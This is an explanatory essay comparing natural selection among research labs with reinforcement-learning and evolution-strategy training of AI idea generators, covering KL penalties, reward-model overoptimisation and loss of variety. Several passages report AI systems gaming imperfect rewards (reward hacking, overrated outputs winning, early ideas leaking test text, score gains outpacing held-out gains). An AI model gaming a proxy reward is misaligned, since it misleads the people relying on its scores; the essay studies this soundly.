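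1. The program makes 30 versions of the current model by adding small random numbers to all its parameters.
2. Each version answers the training questions and receives a reward. It always gives its most probable answer, so differences in reward come only from the parameters.
3. The program subtracts the random numbers again, which restores the original model.
4. It moves the original parameters towards the random changes that scored above average and away from those that scored below average.

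The last step follows the formula

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + (η/N) Σₙ Zₙεₙ

where θ stands for the parameters, η is the step size, N is the number of versions and εₙ is the set of random numbers behind version n. Zₙ is that version's advantage, calculated as in GRPO.

Suppose a model has a single parameter, set at 50. Four versions with values of 52, 51, 49 and 48 earn 1, 2, 4 and 5 points. With a step size of 0.1, the parameter moves to 49.84, a value that none of the four versions had. In the lab model, the version at 48 would have the best chance of founding a successor, which would usually also be at 48.

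The versions differ at random, as new labs do, their scores reflect their own parameters, and they have a clear parent. But none of them leaves offspring, because the next 30 versions all come from the one updated model. If a field of science worked this way, every lab would close at the end of the year, and a committee would compare the results and write a single handbook for the next 30 labs.

Qiu and colleagues call the number of versions the population size. They needed far fewer versions than earlier studies, which used 10,000 or more for much smaller models. They also think scoring a spread of versions instead of a single model makes reward hacking harder. Kale and colleagues and Tong and colleagues trained their idea generators differently, so neither system has this kind of population, if it is one.

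### One set of parameters for every field

None of the three candidates has members that leave different numbers of offspring, but this hardly matters for a single step of training. Frank shows that the terms in his law, such as the slopes and the metric, are enough to predict the step without knowing how common each variant is. A population and a single model with the same values for these terms would therefore take the same step.

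When the average of a population of labs moves, some labs are still far from it, but a trained system has only its new parameters.

Suppose a careful method has a 5 percent share. In a field of 100 labs, this could mean that five labs always use it. Even if careless labs start publishing more, these five keep using the method at least until they close, and others can learn it from them if standards change. In a generator, a 5 percent share means that each idea has a 5 percent chance of using the method, and every update can change that chance. Developers can save the parameters from an earlier stage, and GRPO's KL penalty pulls the generator back towards its starting model. But a saved copy does no research, so unlike the five labs, it doesn't improve its method in the meantime.

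The boundaries between fields also protect methods. A shortcut that leads to more publications in social psychology can reach crystallography only if people bring it there, and it may not work with crystallographers' instruments. A generator has no such boundaries, since shared parameters can carry a habit from one field to another. In the Alice and Bob experiment, the rewarded training used no questions labelled B, yet the model stopped answering them altogether.

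That experiment linked good answers on A to refusals on B by design, so it can't show how often useful and harmful habits occur together in ordinary models. Good habits might spread in the same way. For example, a generator rewarded for machine-learning ideas that held up in experiments might also begin to propose sounder ideas in medicine.

Sharing parameters also makes errors correlated. Suppose each of 100 independent labs has a 5 percent chance of overrating a certain kind of hypothesis. On average, five labs make this mistake, and the chance that more than 15 do is below one in 10,000. Now suppose all 100 labs get their ideas from one generator, which has the same 5 percent chance of making the mistake. The average is still five labs, but there is a 5 percent chance that all 100 are wrong.

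Real labs are only partly independent. They share textbooks, software and journals, and psychologists in many labs used small samples for decades. Several companies also develop AI systems, although systems trained on similar text may well share blind spots. The contrast is therefore less extreme than in the calculation, but a single widely used generator would remove much of the independence that real science has.

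### What students take from their supervisors

How well separate labs preserve different methods depends partly on how faithfully those methods pass to new labs. Students learn from supervisors, peers and prestigious labs, and several studies have measured the part that comes from supervisors.

The strongest evidence concerns willingness to take risks. Shibayama, Mattsson and Broström (2026), in *Risk in science*, studied life science PhD students and their supervisors in Sweden. Differences between supervisors accounted for about 25 percent of the variance in students' risk-taking, which would correspond to a correlation of about 0.5. The association was stronger when supervisors mentored more often, and it lasted for ten years, even after students had left their PhD university and switched topics.

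Supervisors probably influence how much risk their students take. To test whether adventurous students simply choose adventurous supervisors, Shibayama and colleagues looked at students whose supervisor changed during the PhD. The longer the first supervisor had stayed, the more the student resembled that supervisor and the less they resembled the replacement. Choice alone would not easily explain this pattern.

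Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, found that scientists also resemble their supervisors in how readily they move into new fields. They measured this by the exponent β in F ~ N^β, where N is the number of papers a scientist has published and F is the number of fields those papers cover. Herbert Simon, who worked in psychology, economics, computer science and philosophy, had a β of 0.72, so each doubling of his papers increased his number of fields by about 65 percent. For a specialised physicist with a β of 0.23, the increase was about 17 percent. Among 87,840 scientists, the resemblance was weaker for a supervisor's later students and for students further from their supervisor in career age.

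The same study found that scientists who move between fields publish fewer papers, and that their share among new scientists fell during the twentieth century in all ten disciplines examined. This decline resembles the lab model's prediction. Selection could explain it, since the habit of moving between fields seems partly heritable, but so could the growth of large teams, which need specialists.

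The evidence is weaker for practices closer to rigour. In Haven and colleagues' Dutch data, the correlation between supervisors' and candidates' data sharing was only 0.20 to 0.22, or 4 to 5 percent of the variance. *Questionable research practices in student final theses* reports an average correlation of 0.41 between students' attitudes to such practices and the attitudes they believed their supervisors held. But both measures came from the students, who may have assumed that their supervisors agreed with them.

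A randomised experiment found no clear effect of telling students that a supervisor was permissive. Nguyen, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Biomedical doctoral students' research practices when facing dilemmas*, asked 630 PhD students to respond to short scenarios, such as whether to list a department head as an author of a paper he or she had done no work on. In one of two trials, about half of the students also read that the supervisor in the scenario would accept either choice. On a scale from −5 to 5, their answers were 0.79 points closer to the bad practice than the other students' answers, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.38 to 1.94, which is compatible with no effect or a substantial one. Reading one sentence about a permissive supervisor is also very different from working with one for several years.

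How much of the lab model's decline to expect in real labs depends on how much new labs inherit from their parents. In the earlier example with equal numbers of careful and careless labs, average effort fell by 13 points in one generation because new labs copied their parents exactly. If new labs inherited only half of their parent's difference from the field's average, effort would fall by 6.5 points. If they inherited a fifth, it would fall by 2.6 points.

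Weak inheritance does not necessarily stop the decline. If students get the rest of their habits from the field's current average, that average can keep falling, only more slowly. A fixed outside standard can stop the average from falling all the way to the minimum. Suppose students get half of their habits from their supervisors and half from a methods course that always teaches an effort of 45. If selection lowered effort by 13 points in every generation, the average would settle at 32.

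Inheritance can also determine which kind of research spreads. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) describes a model in which labs do either risky or conservative research. Risky research is more likely to spread if students inherit their supervisor's rate of success. Conservative research tends to win if a supervisor's success with a risky project doesn't improve the student's chances with a new one. Increasing the rewards for risky research may therefore not be enough to make it spread.

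This obstacle is smaller for a generator with a fixed reward model. The reward model tends to give similar ideas similar scores, so a kind of idea that succeeds once is likely to succeed again. If the reward depended on experiments, the success of one bold idea would be weaker evidence that the next would succeed.

### Blind and directed change

From one training step to the next, a generator inherits its own parameters exactly, apart from the update. The update is unlike the lab model's random copying errors, because the training program computes it to raise the reward. Chance still affects the update, because it affects which ideas the generator proposes and therefore which ones get scored.

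If we count the generator as a population of one, selection has no differences to act on, and all of the generator's change belongs to the second term of the Price equation, the difference between parent and successor. The same kind of training is almost pure selection if we count Alice and Bob separately. Both descriptions can be correct. *Darwinism and cultural change* (Godfrey-Smith, 2012) makes a similar point about biology and culture, where which explanations are relevant depends on how finely we look.

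Directed change clearly distinguishes a trained system from the simulated labs, but real labs also learn during their lifetimes, as social psychologists did when they enlarged their samples. A researcher who notices that reviewers like a certain analysis and starts using it is also responding to reward. Smaldino and McElreath acknowledge that incentives affect which new practices people invent as well as which ones spread. They add that deliberate innovation doesn't have to be common, since a successful practice can spread quickly once someone introduces it.

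Real labs therefore fall between the simulated labs and the trained system. Their members can change direction deliberately, but early training has a lasting effect, as the Swedish study found for risk-taking. Lin, Risha and their colleagues found that scientists generally stay attached to literature they encountered early in their careers. Researchers also learn separately, each from a limited number of papers and reviews, so they can draw different lessons. In a trained system, every scored idea updates the same parameters.

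AI systems can also form a population if each one keeps its own history. *Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a simulation in which language models play the part of more than 40,000 researchers across 61 separate worlds. Each researcher has its own expertise, reputation, budget and memory of past reviews, and leaves the field when its budget runs out.

Some of the simulated researchers were explorers, who favoured topics far from their earlier work. After ten years, 41.1 percent of them were still active, compared with about 53 percent of those who extended their earlier work or moved into nearby areas. If these three strategies had started equally common and nobody new had joined, the explorers' share would have fallen from 33 to 28 percent.

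This is selection among separate individuals, but it works only through survival, because researchers don't train students at any stage of the simulated year. The population may also be less varied than it looks. If all the researchers run on the same language model, they have different memories and strategies but the same parameters, so they could share the same mistakes.

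## How strong and how fast is selection in each case?

The lab model replaces one of its 100 labs at each step, so a lab lasts 100 steps on average and a run of one million steps covers 10,000 lab lifetimes. If a real lab lasts 30 years, that is 300,000 years. Only about two such lifetimes have passed since 1960. If a generation is instead the time between the founding of a lab and the founding of a student's lab, which might be 13 years, there have still been only about five generations.

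### How long the simulated decline takes

Smaldino and McElreath plot the rise in power over 100,000 steps but the fall in effort over the full million. The effort curve is an average of 50 runs, which hides what happens in each one. In *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018) rebuilt the version in which only effort evolves and ran it 500 times for 800,000 steps, or 8,000 lifetimes, each. In many runs, the false-positive rate rose slowly at first and then very steeply to its maximum. All but one of the 500 runs had the steep rise, but it began at different times, so the average looks more gradual than a typical run.

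Part of the steepness comes from the formula for false positives. A fall in effort from 75 to 15 raises the false-positive rate by 15 percentage points, while a fall from 15 to 1 raises it by another 47.

When replication can evolve too, the decline takes even longer. In the corrected simulation by Kohrt and colleagues, effort took more than 10,000 lifetimes to settle at a low value.

The simulated decline is slow largely because new variation is scarce. One new lab in 100 differs from its parent, so the whole field gets about one changed lab per lifetime. Half of these changes raise effort, and the average size of a change is 0.8 points. Even if every reduction spread to the whole field and every increase disappeared, effort would fall by only 0.4 points per lifetime, and the fall from 75 to 1 would take about 185 lifetimes, or more than 5,000 years. The simulation takes longer because many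 reductions die out by chance.

These rates of change are assumptions. Real students surely depart from their supervisors' methods more often than one time in 100, and by more than a point or so. Real labs also already differ from each other, and in the earlier example of a field split equally between careful and careless labs, average effort fell by 13 points in one generation.

The lab model therefore supports a claim about the direction of change but provides very little evidence about its pace. If research methods have deteriorated noticeably since 1960, either labs must already have differed widely, giving selection large differences to act on, or researchers must have changed their methods by imitation or deliberate choice. Sample sizes in psychology grew within about ten years, which shows that change by imitation or deliberate choice can be fast.

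### Measuring selection in nats

KL divergence can serve as a common unit for comparing the strength of selection in labs and in training, because it measures how far selection moves any probability distribution. For example, choosing at random from the top quarter of a population moves the distribution by ln 4, or about 1.4 nats.

A parent in the lab model is the lab with the most points among ten picked at random. Give every lab a rank u between 0 (fewest points) and 1 (most points). All ranks are equally common before selection. The winner's rank has the density 10u⁹, because the other nine labs must all rank lower. The KL divergence is the average of ln(10u⁹) among winners:

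KL = ln 10 − 9/10 ≈ 1.4 nats

Picking the best of ten is about as selective as picking at random from the top quarter. The strength of selection for the best of n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 0.6 nats for the best of four and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) treats this formula as an upper bound. Simulated labs often have equal points, so selection among them is somewhat weaker than the formula gives.

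Much of this selection doesn't change methods, because a lab's points also depend on its age and luck. A careful lab has about seven papers after 90 steps, while a careless lab with an effort of 15 has only about six after 30. Luck matters even more when labs are nearly alike. Over 100 steps, a lab with an effort of 75 publishes 7.8 papers on average, with a standard deviation of 2.7, and reducing its effort by one raises that average by only 0.05.

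The 1.4 nats are an upper limit, and selection on methods may fall far below it. If all labs have the same effort, winners still have more points than losers, but selection moves effort by zero nats. In the example with equal numbers of careful and careless labs, where successors are proportional to publications, the careless share rises from 50 to 72 percent in one generation, a movement of 0.1 nats.

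### Selection for academic posts

Real academic careers have similarly severe bottlenecks. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection*, cite a study that found about five new PhDs for every open tenure-track position in anthropology, and report similar ratios in the biomedical sciences. If universities hired exactly the top fifth by some measure, they would move the distribution of that measure by ln 5, or 1.6 nats. Not every PhD wants an academic job, so the competition is weaker than the ratio suggests. But those who are hired still compete for grants, promotion and students.

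Publication records clearly matter at this stage. Smaldino and colleagues cite figures showing that new assistant professors of psychology hired in the United States and Canada between 2010 and 2015 had 14 publications on average, while first-year postdocs had fewer than seven. Among newly hired cognitive psychologists in Canada, the average rose from 10 in 2006–2011 to 28 by 2016. This increase probably reflects tougher competition and researchers adapting to it, since it was too fast to be the result of many generations of selection.

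Judgements of research are also noisy. Smaldino and colleagues list many studies in which reviewers of the same grant application, conference paper or journal article agreed only weakly. A scientist's record therefore depends partly on which reviewers they happened to get.

Hiring by publication record selects only weakly for research habits that have little correlation with that record. Suppose universities hire the top fifth of candidates by publication record. If a research habit determined the record completely, those hired would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean candidate in that habit. If the correlation were only 0.2, they would average about 0.28 standard deviations above the mean. Imperfect inheritance of the habit would further reduce the effect on the next generation.

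Weaker selection doesn't necessarily change the outcome. According to Kohrt and colleagues, the 2019 simulation by Smaldino and colleagues chose parent labs with probability proportional to their pay-offs, rather than by a contest among ten labs, and the results were similar. But weaker selection takes longer, which gives other influences, such as new journal rules, more time to work against it.

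### How far the KL penalty lets a generator move

In training, the developers can limit the total movement directly by choosing β, the weight of the KL penalty. If training ran until it found the best possible policy, the result would be

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model and r(y) is the reward of idea y. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) calls this an exponential tilt of the starting model. Every idea keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, and the program then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

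Suppose a careless style makes up 1 percent of a generator's ideas and scores one point higher than the rest. With the penalty β at 1, the style's odds grow by a factor of e, about 2.7, and its share rises to only 2.7 percent. With β at 0.2, its share rises to 60 percent, and halving β to 0.1 brings it to 99.6 percent.

The penalties used for the two idea generators would hardly limit them. Kale and colleagues set β to 0.01, and neighbouring citation classes differ by 1.25 points in reward. At the optimum, training would multiply the odds of an idea one class higher by e¹²⁵, a number with 55 digits. This figure is rough because GRPO rescales rewards within each group, but the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. Tong and colleagues used a β ten times smaller, with rewards from 0 to 1.

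In practice, the amount of training limits these systems. A style with an initial probability of one in a billion could take over completely if training reached the optimum. But Tong and colleagues' generator wrote only 32,000 ideas during training, so such a style would almost certainly never have appeared and been rewarded.

Each training step also moves the generator very little. If a kind of idea goes from 2 to 2.1 percent, as in an earlier example, the movement is about 0.000025 nats, compared with up to 1.4 for a generation of simulated labs. But when steps go in the same direction, the total movement grows faster than the number of steps. After 100 such steps, the idea's share is 12 percent and the movement is 0.12 nats, nearly 5,000 times as large. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports this pattern in language models trained without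 a penalty, where the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

They also warn against using nats to compare different methods of optimisation. In their experiments, gradient training needed many more nats than picking the best of n answers to achieve the same improvement. Some changes to a model increase the KL divergence without affecting the reward, while a small, well-targeted change can affect the reward a lot. The comparison with labs is therefore useful for finding limits, but the same number of nats doesn't imply the same effect.

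A KL penalty always pulls the generator back towards the same starting model, even if weakly. The lab model has no such pull towards its starting effort of 75, because each generation of labs varies around the previous one. This difference holds whichever unit is used.

### Why more optimisation can help and then harm

A reward model that is right about most ideas can still be badly wrong about a few. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates this with a model that has three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49 percent each and true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 2 percent and a true quality of 0.4, but a flaw in the reward model gives it the highest reward.

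Suppose the three rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The optimum then changes with β as follows:

| β | Best output | Middling output | Overrated output | Average reward | Average true quality | Nats from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 68% | 28% | 5% | 0.49 | 0.79 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| 0.05 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
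| 0.02 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 | 3.05 |

At first, the model mostly shifts from the middling output to the best one, and the reward model ranks these two correctly. Once the middling output has nearly disappeared, the reward can rise further only if the model produces the overrated output more often. The average reward rises from each row of the table to the next, so it doesn't show that quality has started to fall.

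Gao and colleagues measured this effect, called overoptimisation, in 2022. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as the true standard and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised language models against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the large one. The true score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, it followed the formula

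R = d(a − bd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/2b and is gone by d = a/b, when the KL divergence is four times as large. For gradient training, ln d replaces the last d, so the decline is more gradual. A KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early. It did not lead to a better score at the same distance from the starting model.

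*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for gradient training also fitted methods that learn directly from human comparisons, without a separate reward model.

However, random errors in a reward model don't by themselves make quality fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the reward equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, quality keeps rising with the reward, but more slowly. If noise accounts for half of the variance in rewards, quality rises half as much as the reward does. Quality falls only when the errors have a different pattern, for example when the highest rewards go mostly to ideas that the reward model overrates.

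Research since 2022 has found more than one possible curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that choose among a model's answers. Depending on the conditions, quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

The lab model fits two of these descriptions, depending on what we want from science. As effort falls, the share of published findings that are false and the number of true findings per lab both rise from the start. Science would therefore get worse immediately for a reader who has to rely on individual papers, but improve steadily for someone who could somehow recognise the true findings.

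### How much data a reward needs

Newer work also relates overoptimisation to the amount of data behind the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, consider a reward model trained on M comparisons between answers. They assume that the true qualities of possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The improvement over the starting model then can't exceed

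σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where K is the permitted KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the distance from the starting model limits the improvement. When K is large, the data limit it, and moving further risks optimising errors.

More data raises this limit very slowly, because doubling the number of comparisons adds at most 0.7 nats to the useful distance. To test the prediction, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true standard and trained smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best improvement they could achieve grew with the square root of ln M, as predicted. The same trend appeared when they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, although the fit was slightly worse. They did not test the law with human judgements or with gradient training of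 the model that writes the answers.

Tong and colleagues trained their judge on 720,341 pairs of papers. By the formula, the limit would be about 14 nats if every paper were relevant to every prompt, and about 5 if only one in 10,000 were. The assumptions are too simple for either number to be a safe target, but the estimates suggest that even a very large citation dataset can support only a limited amount of optimisation.

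More citation data would also leave citations themselves an imperfect proxy for scientific value.

Developers can retrain the reward model on new outputs as the generator changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeating this can slow overoptimisation, but each round helps less. If the reward model is trained on citations, labels for the new outputs would take years to arrive.

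### Does training select harder?

The best argument that training selects harder is that it gets far more feedback. A careful simulated lab publishes about eight papers in its lifetime, while Tong and colleagues' generator received 32,000 scores in one training run. Suppose half of the generator's ideas were in one style and half in another, and one style won one percentage point more of its comparisons. By a rough calculation, that difference would be almost three times the sampling error. In the lab model, chance would hide an advantage of this size in any single lab's career.

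AI idea generators also get feedback sooner than scientists do. A scientist may wait months for a review and years for a job decision, and can't easily tell which part of a paper made the difference. A reward model scores an idea in seconds, and the training program adjusts every parameter in response. Selection that would take many academic generations can fit into a single training run, although rare styles spread slowly at first.

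This precision applies only to what the reward model predicts, and both citation-trained reward models make many errors. Random errors average out over thousands of scores. But if a reward model consistently gives higher scores to confident claims, more scores train the generator more reliably to make such claims.

The strength of selection also depends on the form of the reward. Kale and colleagues' scale has a highest class, so selection weakens as more of the generator's ideas reach it. If 80 percent of ideas are in the top class, about 41 percent of groups of four contain only top-class ideas, and the scores in those groups have no effect on training. Tong and colleagues' tournament has no such ceiling, because the judge has to prefer one idea in every pair, however good both are. Selection therefore continues for as long as the ideas differ in ways that the judge consistently rewards.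 The tournament resembles the lab model in this respect, since new labs in that model always go to those with more points than their rivals.

Training therefore selects faster and with less noise than either the lab model or real universities, but it doesn't necessarily produce a larger total change in the generator. Developers can stop after a few hundred steps or raise β, whereas the simulated labs keep evolving for 10,000 lifetimes with no such limit.

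To stop training at the right time, developers need to know when quality begins to fall. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak because they treated a second reward model's scores as the true quality. For a citation-trained idea generator, the equivalent would be to carry out ideas from several stages of training and compare the results. Neither Tong and colleagues nor Kale and colleagues did this. Other language models rated their generators above the starting models, but either generator could already be past its peak.

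## Which process explores more widely?

Selection can spread only the methods and ideas that somebody has tried. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had language models propose improvements to two machine-learning programs and tested the proposals automatically. They used the scores to guide an evolutionary search and, separately, to train an idea generator. The search found much better methods than the ones it started with. Training raised the average score but not the best one, and by the end the generator was proposing one of two simple changes almost every time.

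### Testing ideas automatically

In this system, a language model turns each idea into code. It writes ten versions of the changes, tries up to twice to repair a version that doesn't fit the existing program, and submits the first one that fits. Other software then finds free processors, runs the experiment and returns the score.

The first task was to improve GRPO itself. The baseline program used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics and reached 48.0 percent accuracy within a fixed time. The second task was to speed up the training of a 124-million-parameter language model. The baseline program needed 35.9 minutes to reach a target loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. To keep all experiments on this task the same length, Si and colleagues ran each idea for 25 minutes and scored it as one divided by the final loss. They also locked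 the evaluation settings because some early ideas had leaked future text into the test.

The search used three of the strongest models of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, with fixed parameters. In the first round, a model proposed 50 ideas for the first task or 80 for the second. After that, about half of the requests included successful earlier ideas and asked for variants that combined their strengths. The rest included a random selection of earlier ideas and asked for something completely different. The share of these requests shrank as the search went on.

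Within ten rounds, the search reached 69.4 percent on the first task, slightly above the 68.8 percent that the best student achieved in a Stanford course that set the same problem. On the second task, it cut the training time to 19.7 minutes, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

Even the search stopped exploring fairly soon. Ideas kept improving with Opus, but improvement levelled off early with the other two models. With Sonnet, the search found near the start that a simpler rule without GRPO's clipping worked better on the first task, and all later rounds exploited that rule.

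For gradient training, Si and colleagues used GRPO on Qwen3-30B, a smaller open model, with groups of 256 ideas for the first task and 128 for the second. Ideas that failed to run scored zero. The average score rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds on the first task, and from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds on the second. The best score in each round fluctuated without a clear trend.

On the second task, two simple changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas per round at the start and 119 at the end. One replaces the network's standard method of rescaling internal signals with a closely related one. The other averages the model's parameters over recent training steps.

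### Why simple ideas won

The generator reasons in writing before it proposes an idea. Si and colleagues found that ideas that followed the longest reasoning more often failed to run than those that followed the shortest. The researchers suspect that longer reasoning leads to more complicated ideas, which are harder to turn into working code. Because ideas that failed to run scored zero, training favoured short reasoning and simple ideas.

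The scoring made this pressure very strong on the second task. An idea that ran and matched the baseline's loss of 3.255 scored 0.307, while the best idea from the search, with a loss of 3.141, scored 0.318. Running at all therefore added about 27 times as much to the score as the largest improvement any search found. An idea that good would have to run more than 96 percent of the time to score higher on average than a safe idea that always ran. On the first task, where the corresponding scores were 0.48 and 0.694, the threshold was 69 percent.

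The average score may have risen without the working ideas getting better. If every idea that ran on the second task had only matched the baseline, an increase in the share of working ideas from 63 to 80 percent would have produced the whole gain.

The two simple changes also had an advantage because they already made up 40 percent of the generator's ideas. An ordinary gradient gives common outputs a larger push than rare ones, as in the earlier calculation with equally rewarded styles.

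An average is a poor measure of success in research. A researcher who tests 128 ideas will use the best one and discard the rest, so one breakthrough and 127 failures would be an excellent result, even though the average would be close to zero.

### Search and training with the same model

This experiment can't show whether selection explores better than gradient training in general. The models in the search were stronger, saw earlier results and were explicitly asked for new kinds of ideas, while the smaller model in training received the same prompt every time. Training had the advantage of testing more ideas, about 8,700 on the second task compared with 800 in each search.

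*ThetaEvolve* (2025) comes closer to a matched test because it compares search alone with search plus gradient training in the same model. The combination consistently did better across two open models and four difficult problems. A model trained this way also progressed faster when it returned to searching with fixed parameters, and some of the benefit carried over to other problems. The system keeps a large pool of earlier solutions and penalises the model for resubmitting a strong one without trying to improve it. Gradient training can evidently help exploration when something else preserves variety.

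Search can also narrow without gradient training. In *Beneath the Diff*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied systems in which a language model repeatedly edits an experiment and the program keeps each edit that improves the score. Over 500 rounds, the edits still looked as different from each other as before, but the number of distinct kinds of change fell by 50 to 70 percent. The researchers think that the models already preferred to adjust settings such as the learning rate, and that keeping only successful edits strengthened this preference. By round 300, the gains in the score were 2.0 to 2.6 times as large as the gains on separate tests. These systems keep only one current version of the experiment, so unlike a field with many labs, they can't preserve an approach that is temporarily behind.

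Zou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *REI*, found a similar hidden narrowing in a generator that proposes improvements to software such as recommender systems, which choose what to show to customers. The generator was trained with GRPO, using a reward model that had learned from past changes to such software and whether they had worked. During training, measures of variety in methods changed by 18 to 29 percent, while those for wording changed by only 2 to 8 percent.

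A more accurate reward model made the concentration worse. Zou and colleagues compared three reward models, which picked the better of two changes 55, 67 and 83 percent of the time. After training, the most common family of methods made up 49.1, 58.8 and 62.5 percent of the ideas respectively. We would expect this if one family usually scores best, because a more accurate reward model would favour that family more reliably.

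Concentration isn't always harmful. In this case, the average predicted score and the best of eight both rose on the training task, whereas the best score in Si and colleagues' experiment did not. But on other tasks, the average fell slightly and the best of eight hardly changed. Ideas from the less common families also became less likely to succeed. A generator narrowed in this way may be useful for the current problem but poorly suited to the next one.

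### One try or many

Evolution strategies test many slightly altered copies of a model. They allow a closer comparison because researchers can train the same model with evolution strategies or with gradients. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) compares evolution strategies with reinforcement learning, the family of reward-based methods that includes GRPO. The researchers used models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and measured the accuracy of a single answer and the chance that at least one of many answers is right.

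If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems. A model that always solves one and never the other scores 50 percent, however many tries it gets. A model that solves each problem 40 percent of the time does worse on a single try, but with 16 tries at each it will almost always solve both. The second model is more useful for discovery, provided somebody can recognise a right answer.

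On simple mathematics problems, models trained by reinforcement learning usually did better with a single try, while models trained by evolution strategies did better with more than about two. In one family of models, the untrained version eventually overtook the version trained by reinforcement learning when both had enough tries, but it never overtook the version trained by evolution strategies.

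Hayes and colleagues also counted the problems that a model with 7 billion parameters gained and lost on three harder tests. After training with evolution strategies, it solved 84 problems it had previously got wrong and failed on 24 it had previously solved. The version trained by reinforcement learning gained 52 and lost 106. In more than a quarter of those 106 losses, it gave nearly the same wrong answer every time, so more tries would hardly have helped.

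These results call for caution, partly because Hayes and colleagues belong to the group that develops this use of evolution strategies. On the harder tests, they compared their models with public ones that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning, and whose training also differed in other ways. For models with 32 billion parameters, evolution strategies clearly led on one of the three tests and were only competitive on the other two. All the tasks were in mathematics, and finding a known right answer is easier to measure than finding a good research idea.

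A separate group, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), gave both methods the same amount of computation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* and found the same pattern with smaller differences. The first three models in the table trained on simple mathematics and took six tests, including some in science and programming. The fourth trained on harder mathematics and took four mathematics tests. The figures are average percentages of problems solved.

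| Model | Tries | Before training | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1 | 41.0 | 42.9 | 41.5 |
| | 32 | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.9 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1 | 44.1 | 47.1 | 45.9 |
| | 32 | 78.6 | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1 | 60.1 | 61.0 | 59.6 |
| | 32 | 83.0 | 81.5 | 83.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill, 1.5 billion | 1 | 47.7 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| | 32 | 77.4 | 78.0 | 78.9 |

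Evolution strategies led GRPO by 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points with 32 tries, but GRPO led by 1.2 to 3.0 points on a single try. On the harder mathematics, GRPO also improved the 32-try result, so it doesn't always reduce the range of problems a model can solve. On tests outside mathematics, both methods left the fourth model slightly worse at 32 tries than before training.

Evolution strategies may have a different drawback. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained one model on four tasks in turn, using either evolution strategies or GRPO. The two methods reached similar accuracy, but evolution strategies moved the parameters about 90 to 110 times as far. Evolution strategies also lowered accuracy on a test of general knowledge from 77.5 to 73.8 percent, while GRPO raised it to 78.3 percent. On a test of following instructions, however, evolution strategies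 gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that models trained with evolutionary strategies progressively lost earlier skills. Ba and colleagues dispute how general this is, because the evidence came from one model, one task and a small training set, which they think the model had overfitted. In their own tests, models mostly kept their earlier skills.

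Any variety that evolution strategies preserve doesn't come from the survival of the best copies. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) found that a model can keep improving even when all 30 altered copies score worse than the original. The copies' relative scores still indicate which directions are less harmful, and averaging over the copies cancels much of the random error. Following only the best copy worked less well. By contrast, if every new lab in a field did worse than its parent, selection could at most keep the old methods.

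### Do labs take bigger risks?

The lab model explores very little. Smaldino and McElreath allow only small random changes, so the field can't move directly to a very different combination of traits, however successful it would be. The labs don't explore topics either, since they draw their hypotheses blindly.

In *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, the philosopher Cailin O'Connor adapts the model to ask whether selection favours risky research. A conservative lab succeeds with 80 percent of its projects and earns 1 point per success. A risky lab earns between 2 and 20 points per success, depending on the simulation, but succeeds less often. Its success rate is

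p = max(0, cx² − 0.02)

where x is a random number between 0 and 1, and c controls how promising risky research is. With c at 0.2, about a third of risky labs never succeed, and the best succeed 18 percent of the time. New labs usually come from a contest among ten, as in the original model.

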